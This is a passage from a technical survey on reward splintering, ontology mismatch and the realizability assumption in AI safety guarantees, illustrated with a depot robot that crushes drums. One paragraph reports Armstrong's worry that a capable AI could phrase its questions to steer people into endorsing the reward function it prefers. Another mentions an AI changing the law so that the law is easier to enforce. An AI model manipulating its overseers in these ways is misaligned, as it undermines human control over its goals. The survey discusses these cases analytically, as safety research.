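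A new feature causes trouble when it distinguishes cases that the intended concept also treats differently. Stuart Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* treats a word such as "happiness" as a label for a bundle of features that usually occur together. Model splintering happens when those features stop occurring together and the label no longer fits well. Reward splintering happens when a reward depends on such a label.

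In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI gets a reward of 1 when a person clicks "happy" in a survey after an interaction. Adding a feature for the person's mood beforehand helps the AI predict clicks, and the meaning of the reward stays clear. The AI then adds a feature for smiling and finds that, in its training data, people smiled in almost exactly the cases where they clicked "happy", so the reward might depend on either the click or the smile. The difference matters mainly when a smiling person leaves without filling in the survey, or a bored person clicks at random.

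An AI's own influence can also give a concept two meanings. Armstrong imagines an AI that enforces the law. During training, the AI's actions don't affect the content of the law. Once the AI is powerful enough to affect legislation, "the law is enforced" could mean that people obey the existing law or that the AI has obtained a law that is easier to enforce. New features can also help. If the AI's goals of pleasing people and enforcing the law conflict, it might discover that both are things its programmers approve of, and use approval to settle the conflict.

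Armstrong proposes a way to detect reward splintering. Each candidate reward function gets a weight based on its simplicity and its fit to the labels. The test takes the weighted average of the best result possible under each candidate, then subtracts the best result possible under the weighted average of the candidates. For an ordinary dry drum, two equally weighted candidates might both value crushing at 1, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. For a reactive drum, one candidate still values crushing at 1, but the other values it at −99. The best results are 1 for crushing and 0 for setting the drum aside, which average 0.5. Under the averaged reward, crushing is worth −49, so the best choice is to set the drum aside for 0. The difference is now 0.5, so the robot should become more conservative or ask people for more labels. But the robot can make this calculation only once it has a feature for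 reactivity, because its old descriptions can't express two candidates that agree about the ordinary drum and disagree about the reactive one.

Some changes go further and replace the old model's terms. De Blanc describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. John Wentworth's forum post *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, an accurate model contains nothing that the wish could refer to. According to Wentworth, an AI that tries to help may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's world model, but if it uses a better one, the variables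 that the person's values depend on may be undefined.

In such cases g may not exist. As a function, it must assign exactly one old description to every new one, and a new situation may have no old description that fits, or several that fit equally well. A probabilistic map can deal with several but not with none. One could still define g arbitrarily, but the goal that resulted would be arbitrary too. (Raw sensor records survive a change of theory, so hypotheses defined over those avoid this particular problem.)

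*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats finding the right correspondence as a learning problem. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond, and a prediction model forecasts what a camera will show. People want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a "reporter" to answer questions using the prediction model's internal variables. An honest reporter would be a map like g, learned from data, that computes each human concept from those variables. For example, if the model records what is at every point in space, the reporter can look up the diamond's position and convert it into "in the vault" or "out of the country".

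A different reporter could predict what a person would conclude from the video. Both reporters give the same answers whenever people label correctly, so the labels can't determine which one training produces. They differ when a thief has tampered with the camera so well that no person could tell.

Christiano and colleagues then consider letting people adopt the best predictive model themselves, so that they can label the harder cases. Their counterexample, "ontology mismatch", is that this model may have no variables for diamonds or robbers, so it is unclear how people could use it to label anything except the observations. They hope that people who examined such a model closely could still recognise the right correspondence, but they have no procedure that they can show would always work. They don't think a neat mismatch between two theories of physics is very likely, and they worry more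 about models whose workings don't resemble anything a person would call an abstraction.

### Why realizability fails

The case against realizability at the depot has three premises:

1. The guarantee requires the intended concept to be in H.
2. Every hypothesis in H is a function of the old descriptions.
3. The intended concept gives different answers for two situations that have the same old description.

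Every hypothesis in H is constant on every group (premise 2), but the intended concept is not (premise 3). The intended concept is therefore outside H, so the guarantee does not apply (premise 1). This holds for every class of functions of the old descriptions, however large.

This argument does not depend on when the engineers bought the reactivity test. Crushing a reactive drum was dangerous before anyone knew such drums existed, so the right rule was missing from H on the first day, when the robot's record was still perfect. The new world model only made it possible to state the missing rule. Falsely certain KWIK learners are in the same position as the robot before their designers discover the problem.

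Pessimism does not help while the robot keeps its old hypotheses. Of the sixteen rules, only "never crush" avoids every dangerous mistake, and the first label for a harmless drum eliminates that rule.

Premise 1 holds for the guarantee that every answer is accurate, but not for every result. KWIK's limit on the number of questions, for example, still holds without realizability. Giving up premise 2 means changing the hypothesis class. The other ways to avoid the conclusion are to weaken premise 1, by requiring only that the concept be close to a member of H, or to deny premise 3.

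### Whether a near match is enough

Several guarantees tolerate a class that is slightly wrong, and the error formula shows how much this helps. Suppose the old model lacks only colour, and crushing a yellow drum is worth 0.9 instead of 1 because the paint is harder to clean off. The largest spread is 0.1, so some old reward function is never wrong by more than 0.05. If this near match stays in the set of plausible rewards, Zhan and colleagues' bound worsens by twice the worst-case error, or 0.1, which the depot could accept.

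For reactivity, the error is at least 50, so the same bound gets worse by at least 100. That is the full difference between a safely crushed drum and a fire, so the bound no longer rules anything out. Approximate realizability is therefore enough when the missing distinctions matter little, but it fails for the ones that prompted the demand for zero serious errors.

A defender could measure the error on average instead. If 0.5% of dry, unlabelled drums are reactive, the rule "crush" is right about 99.5% of them. One can go further and change the target. The average reward for crushing a drum with a given old description is

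f(x) = average of R over the drums that g maps to x.

This is by definition a function of the old description, so it is always expressible, and any class that contains every such function contains it. To the robot, reactivity is then noise in the labels, which KWIK algorithms for noisy data can average out.

If 0.5% of drums are reactive, the average reward for crushing is 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5, so a robot that maximizes average reward should crush. If the share rises to 2%, the average is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, and the robot should stop crushing. The break-even share is 1%. The reward for each kind of drum has not changed, but the function f has, and the labels from the earlier period support the old f, which is now wrong.

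So the average is a fixed target only as long as the mix of situations within each group stays the same, which exchangeability would ensure. But KWIK learning was supposed to work without exchangeability, even when an opponent chooses the drums, and an opponent could choose only reactive ones. Measuring the error on average therefore preserves realizability only by adding a second assumption. It also allows some fires as long as the average error is low.

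### Whether anyone intended anything about the new cases

When the supervisors labelled the training drums, they had never heard of contents that react under pressure. One could argue that they therefore had no intention about such drums, and that "harmless" meant only what could be expressed in the old terms. If so, premise 3 is false.

This is hard to believe about the drums. The supervisors wanted to prevent fires, whatever the cause. If a drum they had called harmless caught fire in the crusher, they would admit they had been wrong, not claim they had meant something else by "harmless". So their intention covered the new case, even though it fell outside their descriptions.

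*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) gives a general account of why a word can keep its reference when theories change. It responds to Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who held that scientific revolutions change what words such as "mass" refer to. Norton compares reference to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and a bag of them weighs 51, there must be ten coins, because the count has to be a whole number. Similarly, a slightly wrong description can pick out the right thing if there is no better candidate nearby. Where possible referents are close together, a small change in theory can move a word from one to another. For "harmless to crush", the obvious rival is "dry and unlabelled", which fits the training labels just as well but would be a strange thing for the supervisors to care about for its own sake.

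Other words do have more than one close candidate for what they refer to. The classic discussion is Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field argued that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that the term then "partially refers" to both. His example is "mass" as Newtonians used it. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. An object with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg, so it is less massive than a stationary 1.1 kg object by rest mass but more massive by relativistic mass. At 300 metres per second, the two measures differ by about one part in two trillion, so no label a Newtonian ever gave could show which one "mass" meant.

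In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that make today's terms indeterminate in ways nobody can yet recognise. He also reports an objection by Steve Leeds, who accepts that terms in earlier theories can be indeterminate but denies that it makes sense to say this of one's own. On either view, someone designing a reward function can't list the troublesome cases in advance. Papineau (1996) is more reassuring. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, he agrees that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but argues that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate.

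The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that most concepts about the observable world have gaps of this kind, a feature he called "open texture" in 1945. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, and a metal that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. He distinguished open texture from vagueness. We can make "tall" precise by choosing a height, but we can't close every gap in "gold" because we can't foresee them all.

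Shapiro and Roberts take a less fanciful example from Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" was once perfectly clear because the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, but medical technology separated these roles. Suppose a hospital AI is told to send test results to "the mother". Its old records have one field for her name, and its new records have two. When the two names differ, no single old record fits the case. A result about an inherited disease may concern one woman and a result about a complication of pregnancy the other. The staff who gave the instruction may never have thought about which woman they meant.

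Such a gap differs from ordinary ignorance, though the two are easy to confuse. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann himself for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The danger of reactive drums was a fact the supervisors didn't know but could have discovered, whereas the hospital staff could know everything about both women and still have to decide.

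Real indeterminacy weakens premise 3, but it does not restore realizability. Suppose two readings of a concept fit equally well with everything anyone has said or wanted. One treats the merged cases alike and is expressible in the old model, while the other separates them and is not. Then there is no fact about whether "the" intended concept is in H, so a proof that assumes it is does not apply. If we count only the cases where both readings agree, H might contain a rule that is right about all of them, but the guarantee would then leave out the new cases, where a guarantee matters most.

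Gaps also tend to close. According to Shapiro and Roberts, when a new case turns up, people may simply decide it, let the word have several meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". If the hospital decides to treat the two women differently, the intended concept separates cases that the old records merge, and from then on premise 3 is true.

A KWIK learner also assumes that when it asks for help by outputting ⊥, the label it receives reveals an answer that already existed. If no answer existed, the person creates one in replying, and the reply may depend on how the system phrases the question. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers an AI that can foresee that different questions would lead people to endorse different reward functions. Such an AI is close to choosing its own goal and getting people to approve it. Armstrong suggests training it on examples of manipulative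 and honest questions, but expects that a sufficiently capable AI could predict and steer the answers to those too.

### Exchangeable cases and expressible concepts

Exchangeability and expressibility can hold or fail separately, so there are four cases. In the table, a concept counts as expressible if it can be expressed for the situations that can arise, even if it goes wrong for drums that never arrive.

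| New situations | Intended concept | Example at the depot | Average coverage (conformal prediction) | Every answer accurate (KWIK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable with old ones | Expressible | More drums from the old suppliers, none of them reactive | Survives | Survives if H contains the right rule |
| Exchangeable with old ones | Inexpressible | 2% of drums are reactive, both before and after | Survives, but the errors can all fall on reactive drums | Fails |
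| Not exchangeable | Expressible | Leaking drums rise from 10% to 30% of arrivals | Fails, unless the depot can correct for the shift | Survives if H contains the right rule |
| Not exchangeable | Inexpressible | A new supplier sends the first reactive drums | Fails | Fails |

Expressibility is necessary but not sufficient for realizability. In an earlier example, the robot that started with only three rules was wrong about drums that its two features could describe.

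Exchangeability has an advantage here because it is a property of the drums, not of the robot's theory about them. If drums are exchangeable under a complete description, they remain exchangeable when the robot records only two or three features, as long as it treats every drum the same way. A new world model therefore does not by itself invalidate a conformal guarantee. However, the labels must all follow the same concept. If the supervisors start counting reactive drums as dangerous, the depot must relabel the old calibration drums before using them with the new ones.

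When drums are exchangeable but the concept is inexpressible, the problem may also show up in the old data. If 2% of drums are reactive, a calibration set of 99 has an 86% chance of containing at least one. If the supervisors correctly label that drum dangerous, the set will contain two drums with the same description but opposite labels. Unless one of the labels is a mistake, this proves that no rule in H is right. A KWIK robot stops asking about a description after one label, so it would miss the contradiction unless the supervisors also labelled some drums at random.

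If a new supplier sends the first reactive drums, the old labels contain no such contradiction. Discoveries that force people to revise a world model often happen this way, because they depend on an event the old model did not predict. The two assumptions are then likely to fail together, and a depot that uses both methods in case one fails would get no warning from the robot's answers before the first fire.

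## Widening the hypothesis class, or letting it grow

The argument against realizability at the depot assumed that every hypothesis is a function of the old descriptions. Engineers can drop that assumption by starting with a class wide enough to contain any concept that turns up later, by adding hypotheses when the world model changes, or by using hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed.

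### Starting with 256 rules

If the engineers had installed the reactivity test on the first day, before anyone suspected that reactivity mattered, the hypothesis class would contain all 256 rules on the eight descriptions, including "harmless to crush". The robot uses the enumeration algorithm, so it asks whenever its remaining rules disagree.

At first only non-reactive drums arrive, and the robot asks four questions, one for each combination of leaking and labelled. The answers leave 2⁴ = 16 rules, one for every way of classifying the four kinds of reactive drum. When the first dry, unlabelled, reactive drum arrives, eight of these rules output "crush" and eight output "don't crush", so the robot asks before it can start a fire. It needs at most four more questions, and all its own answers are correct. This works without anyone knowing in advance that reactivity is dangerous, as long as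 the robot records it.

However, the robot asks as many questions about features that don't matter as about features that do. If there are 20 yes/no features and the robot considers every possible rule, it may have to ask about all 1,048,576 descriptions.

Learning a narrower class takes far fewer questions. If danger depends on at most three of the 20 features, 1,351 questions are enough, even if nobody knows which three. Every such rule is a sum of products of up to three features, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. There are 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 such products, and each question gives one independent equation, as in the route problem. But the depot's rule already uses three features (leaking, labelled and reactive), and a fourth danger sign would put the right rule outside the class again.

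### Every computable world

Designers could give the agent its raw history of observations and rewards instead of features they choose, and let the hypotheses be all the programs that predict what comes next. Cohen and Hutter suggest such a class for their pessimistic agent, containing every "semicomputable" world model (one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). They write that this class is large enough to make the realizability assumption "innocuous".

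There is a good case for this view, because a program can have hidden variables. The class therefore includes worlds in which some dry drums contain a reactive substance that no sensor detects, and a program that models such a world can predict that a certain supplier's drums will burn more often. If scientists later replace their theory of chemistry, the agent only has to shift weight towards programs already in its class.

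The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits alone, and Cohen and Hutter concede that they cannot ensure the weight updates are tractable. They hope that good shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning will eventually help their agent too. Their theorem about unprecedented events uses classes with limits on time and memory, and the real world may exceed any limit that is feasible for an agent. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent in it.

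The true world's prior weight is also tiny. If each extra bit of program halves the weight, a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. This does little harm to prediction, where the penalty is logarithmic and the agent's excess loss never exceeds 1,000 bits. But the safety theorem depends on the weight itself, so keeping the risk of failure at 5% would require 1 − β to be below 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, even before counting the bits needed to describe the event to avoid.

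Such extreme pessimism can leave the agent unable to act. The class also contains worlds that match the true one until some step t and then give no reward, whatever the agent does. Specifying a step among the first million takes only about 30 bits. If the agent is pessimistic enough to guard against an event that takes 100 bits to describe, then at each step it must also consider the world in which reward stops at that step, because this world has a greater weight. Every policy then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent hands each of its first million decisions to its mentor.

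Even this class cannot express everything the designers might mean. Suppose crushing some drums releases a slow poison that no sensor detects and nobody ever traces to the depot. A world with the poison and a world without it produce the same records and rewards forever, so a hypothesis that only predicts records cannot distinguish them. The expressibility condition applies to whole histories as well as single descriptions, and a concept that separates two worlds with identical histories fails it. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail avoids this problem only if one of its theories already defines harm as people intend it.

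### An agent inside its own world model

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* raises the more basic objection that an agent has no room for an exact model of the world, because it is part of that world and much smaller than it. At the depot, an exact model would have to include the robot's computer and the model running on it.

An idealised agent that has unlimited computing power and plans over all computable worlds is not itself computable. If two such agents interact, each one's world contains the other, which no program can reproduce, so neither agent's hypothesis class contains its true world.

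The reflective oracles that Leike and colleagues used in 2016 remove this second obstacle. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a program that queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to give, then gives the other. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with equal probabilities. The program then gives each output half the time, and the prediction is consistent.

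With such oracles, Wyeth and colleagues construct strategies that work in any computable game, even if the players don't know its rules. For any margin ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The players use Thompson sampling: they pick a hypothesis at random according to its weight and follow the best policy for it. This makes them try actions whose results they don't know, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will avoid a first fatal mistake.

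In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe an agent whose hypotheses each cover a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If the true universe is in the hypothesis class, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the future differs from the past. The agent can also treat its own choices as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

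Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to construct a class that includes all computable universes and still satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. Self-reference is therefore no longer a decisive objection to realizability, but the size of the world still is, and a real robot can only approximate a reflective oracle.

### Keeping the old odds

A smaller class that grows would avoid much of this cost. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not allow growth, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays there. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should not change. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes this as

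π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

for all events E and F that the agent could already describe, where π₀ gives the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ those after it.

Suppose the crusher has stopped, and the supervisors give a 60% probability to a jam, 30% to a power cut and 10% to a worn blade. Someone then suggests that the contents reacted, and the supervisors give this 20%. The older explanations fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The supervisors have to choose the 20% themselves, because the rule doesn't determine it. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), the original theory also left out beliefs about future discoveries, which Karni and Vierø added in 2017.

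The philosopher Anna Mahtani objected that the rule can conflict with itself when two descriptions stop applying to the same things. Suppose a drum came from either a paint factory or a dairy, with equal probability, and the paint factory is the only chemical business the supervisors know. They then learn of a second chemical business and give it a 20% probability of having sent the drum. If the paint factory and the dairy keep equal odds, each has a 40% probability. But the probability that a chemical business sent the drum is now 60%, so the odds of a chemical business against the dairy have changed from 1:1 to 3:2. The supervisors could describe all of these events before the discovery, so the rule requires them to preserve both ratios, which is impossible. The same problem arises with "harmless" and "dry and unlabelled", which described the same drums until reactive ones arrived.

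Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raised a different objection, that a new distinction can be relevant to old questions. Suppose the supervisors think a drum is equally likely to have come from an old supplier or a new one. Then they think of reactivity for the first time, and realise that the drum's unusual valve suggests reactive contents, which the new supplier is more likely to handle. They should now think the drum more likely came from the new supplier, although they had already considered both possibilities.

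*Unforeseen Evidence* handles such cases in two steps. The agent first extends its old probabilities and then updates on any information that came with the discovery. Only the first step has to preserve the old ratios. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) develops a model that departs from reverse Bayesianism, and notes that telling someone something can both inform them and make them aware of new possibilities.

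### A catch-all hypothesis

Another approach reserves some probability for theories nobody has thought of. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the explicit ones. When someone proposes a new theory, it takes part of the catch-all's probability, and the older theories keep their relative odds.

In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ in a careful kitchen and 0.00032 in a careless one, so the results strongly favour carelessness over care. But neither hypothesis explains the results well, and she thinks of a third, that her test strips are contaminated and always give positive results. If all three hypotheses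 have equal prior probabilities, the third has a posterior probability of about 99.97%.

Wenmackers and Romeijn don't assign a definite probability to the catch-all or say what it predicts. They accept that the inspector's probabilities are therefore conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she is currently considering. This makes the realizability assumption explicit but does not remove it.

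A catch-all is also hard to use in worst-case planning. Suppose engineers give it a weight of 5% and let it allow any outcome. A robot with β = 0.99 must include the catch-all in the top set, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero and the robot always defers. With β = 0.9, the top set can leave the catch-all out, and the robot behaves as if its list were complete.

The framework covers new theories about a fixed set of possible observations. It covers a new explanation of the fires at the depot, for example, but not a new reactivity test whose results were outside that set. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave changes to the set for later work.

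### Which bounds survive an addition

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that if the true hypothesis joins a Bayesian learner's class late, the usual convergence results apply from then on, provided there is a limit on how many hypotheses people will ever add. Without such a limit, convergence can fail even with the truth in the class.

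The problem comes from hypotheses designed to fit the past. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, someone can propose a hypothesis that predicts exactly those 20 results and then gives heads a 90% chance on the next toss. The true hypothesis gave those results a probability of about one in a million, so even if the new hypothesis has only 1/10,000 of the truth's prior weight, it now outweighs the truth by 105 to 1. If such hypotheses keep arriving at long enough intervals, the learner's predictions never settle. Capping the total prior probability of new hypotheses does not prevent this.

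Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to ignore how well a new hypothesis fits the old data and treat it as if it had predicted that data exactly as well as the learner did. Its starting weight then equals its prior. With a limited budget for new hypotheses, the learner's predictions of the next observation converge to the true probabilities once the truth is in the class. It is still an open question whether its predictions about the whole future also converge.

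This remedy has a drawback in the cases that prompt people to look for new theories. If the food inspector assigns a prior of one third to the strips being contaminated, the probability stays at one third, because the five positive tests don't count. At the depot, the first fire would not raise the probability of the hypothesis that reactive drums burn, even though the hypothesis explains it. The robot would need further evidence, which should come from laboratory tests rather than more fires.

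KWIK enumeration is easier to extend. The learner checks each new hypothesis against the stored labels and adds it if it fits. Every ⊥ still removes at least one hypothesis, so there are fewer ⊥s in total than hypotheses that were ever in the class. Once the true rule is in the class, every answer is correct, but a robot that is certain of a wrong answer doesn't ask the questions that would show the true rule is missing. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that a poor fit to the evidence can prompt the search for a new theory, but the depot's old rule fits its labels perfectly.

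The old labels may also become ambiguous. Suppose the engineers add the reactivity test after the robot has one label for each of the four old descriptions. If they know those drums were non-reactive, 16 of the 256 new rules remain. If the drums are gone and nobody tested them, each label shows only that the rule gives that answer for the reactive version, the non-reactive version or both. This leaves three of the four possible pairs of answers for each old description, so 3⁴ = 81 rules remain, and the robot may need eight more questions instead of four.

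Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem can be applied afresh when the true world joins the class, using its weight at that time. Later additions dilute this weight, but engineers can limit the loss by never giving a new model more than 10% of the total weight and keeping the sum of the shares they give away to at most 50%. The true world then keeps at least 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the weight it would otherwise have. Keeping the old odds is useful here because it preserves the ratio between the weights of the true world and the modified copy that gives no reward after some event. The theorem protects against that event only if the engineers add the copy too.

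For rewards learned from comparisons, enlarging the class from 16 functions to 256 only doubles log|H| in Zhan and colleagues' bound. However, the proof assumes that the class was chosen without looking at the comparisons, so adding a reward function designed to fit them requires fresh data. If the old comparisons included no reactive drums, the coverage factor C can also be infinite for any policy that crushes such drums. The learner can still be guaranteed to do at least as well as its reference policy, provided the true reward is now in the class.

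### Describing only part of the world

The third approach makes each hypothesis less specific. Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced it in 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism. For each action a, an ordinary model gives one probability distribution over outcomes, while a partial model M gives a set of distributions, M(a), that contains every mixture of its members.

Appel and Kosoy call a model true if the actual distribution always lies in the model's set, whatever has happened before. The distribution may change from step to step within the set, and an opponent who has watched the learner may choose it. Several models can be true at once. An action's value under a model is its lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set.

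At the depot, let a safely crushed drum be worth 1, a drum set aside 0.99 and a fire 0, in the same proportions as before. Under a "few fires" model, at most 0.5% of crushed dry drums burn, so crushing one is worth at least 0.995. Under a "some fires" model, up to 20% may burn, so the worst-case value falls to 0.8 and setting the drum aside is better. Neither model includes reactivity, suppliers or the cause of the fires. If the share of reactive drums drifts between 0.1% and 0.4%, both models are true, but any model with a fixed probability of fire would be false.

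Partial models relax realizability in a different way from approximate realizability. Appel and Kosoy point out that methods with an added error term typically need a model that is close to the truth everywhere, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. A partial model can leave what happens outside those regions unspecified.

Their learner competes with every true model in the class. Its regret against M is T times the best worst-case value under M, minus the reward the learner expects to earn in T rounds. They prove that this is at most

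2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

Here dec(ε) measures how much reward per round the learner may have to give up while it cannot distinguish its current beliefs from a better model. The term α bounds the total amount by which the learner's reward forecasts can exceed the reward it earns, and δ is the probability that the forecasting guarantees fail. For a finite class, ε² = ln(2|H|/δ)/T, so ε² grows only logarithmically with the size of the class.

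The forecasts come from an imaginary prediction market. Each model is a bettor that makes money when the market's odds fall outside what the model allows, and an extra bettor profits when the odds are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total money in the market never changes. A bettor that profited reliably would eventually own more than that total, which is impossible, so the forecasts must come to fit every true model.

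For tasks that repeat in episodes of L steps, with S states and A actions, the regret over T episodes grows like L√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes about four times as many episodes, compared with about eight times as many under the best earlier bound. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is unknown whether an efficient one can match this rate in T. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than classical ones in the worst case.

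Realizability now requires only that some true partial model be in the class. Designers can always ensure this by including a model that allows every outcome, but that model's worst-case value is zero, so matching it guarantees nothing. The strength of the guarantee depends on how informative the best true model is. If a new supplier raises the share of reactive drums to 20%, the "few fires" model becomes false. The "some fires" model is still true, so the guarantee falls to about 0.99 per drum, the value of setting every drum aside.

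The guarantee still concerns total reward, not single errors. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 drums, the limit on α is about 470. In these units each fire lowers total reward by 1, so the α term alone allows hundreds of fires.

To keep its regret low, the robot also has to take risks. As long as nothing has burned, the "few fires" model may be true, and if it is, a robot that set every drum aside would add 0.005 to its regret with every drum. The robot therefore has to start crushing drums, and the first reactive one may still catch fire. If the engineers leave out the "few fires" model, the robot can set every drum aside without regret, but it does no useful work.

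The learner also calculates its reward from its action and observation, using a function it knows from the start. Partial models can leave unspecified how drums behave, but they don't supply a missing definition of harm.

Permanent damage is also a problem, because a model counts as true only if it holds after every possible history. If a fire destroys the depot, every later action earns nothing, so both models are false and only the model that allows everything remains true. The bound can handle irreversible mistakes within an episode if the next episode starts afresh. Kosoy's delegating agent avoids permanent traps but needs the true law in its class, so neither method resolves UK AISI's question about traps when the true law is outside the class.
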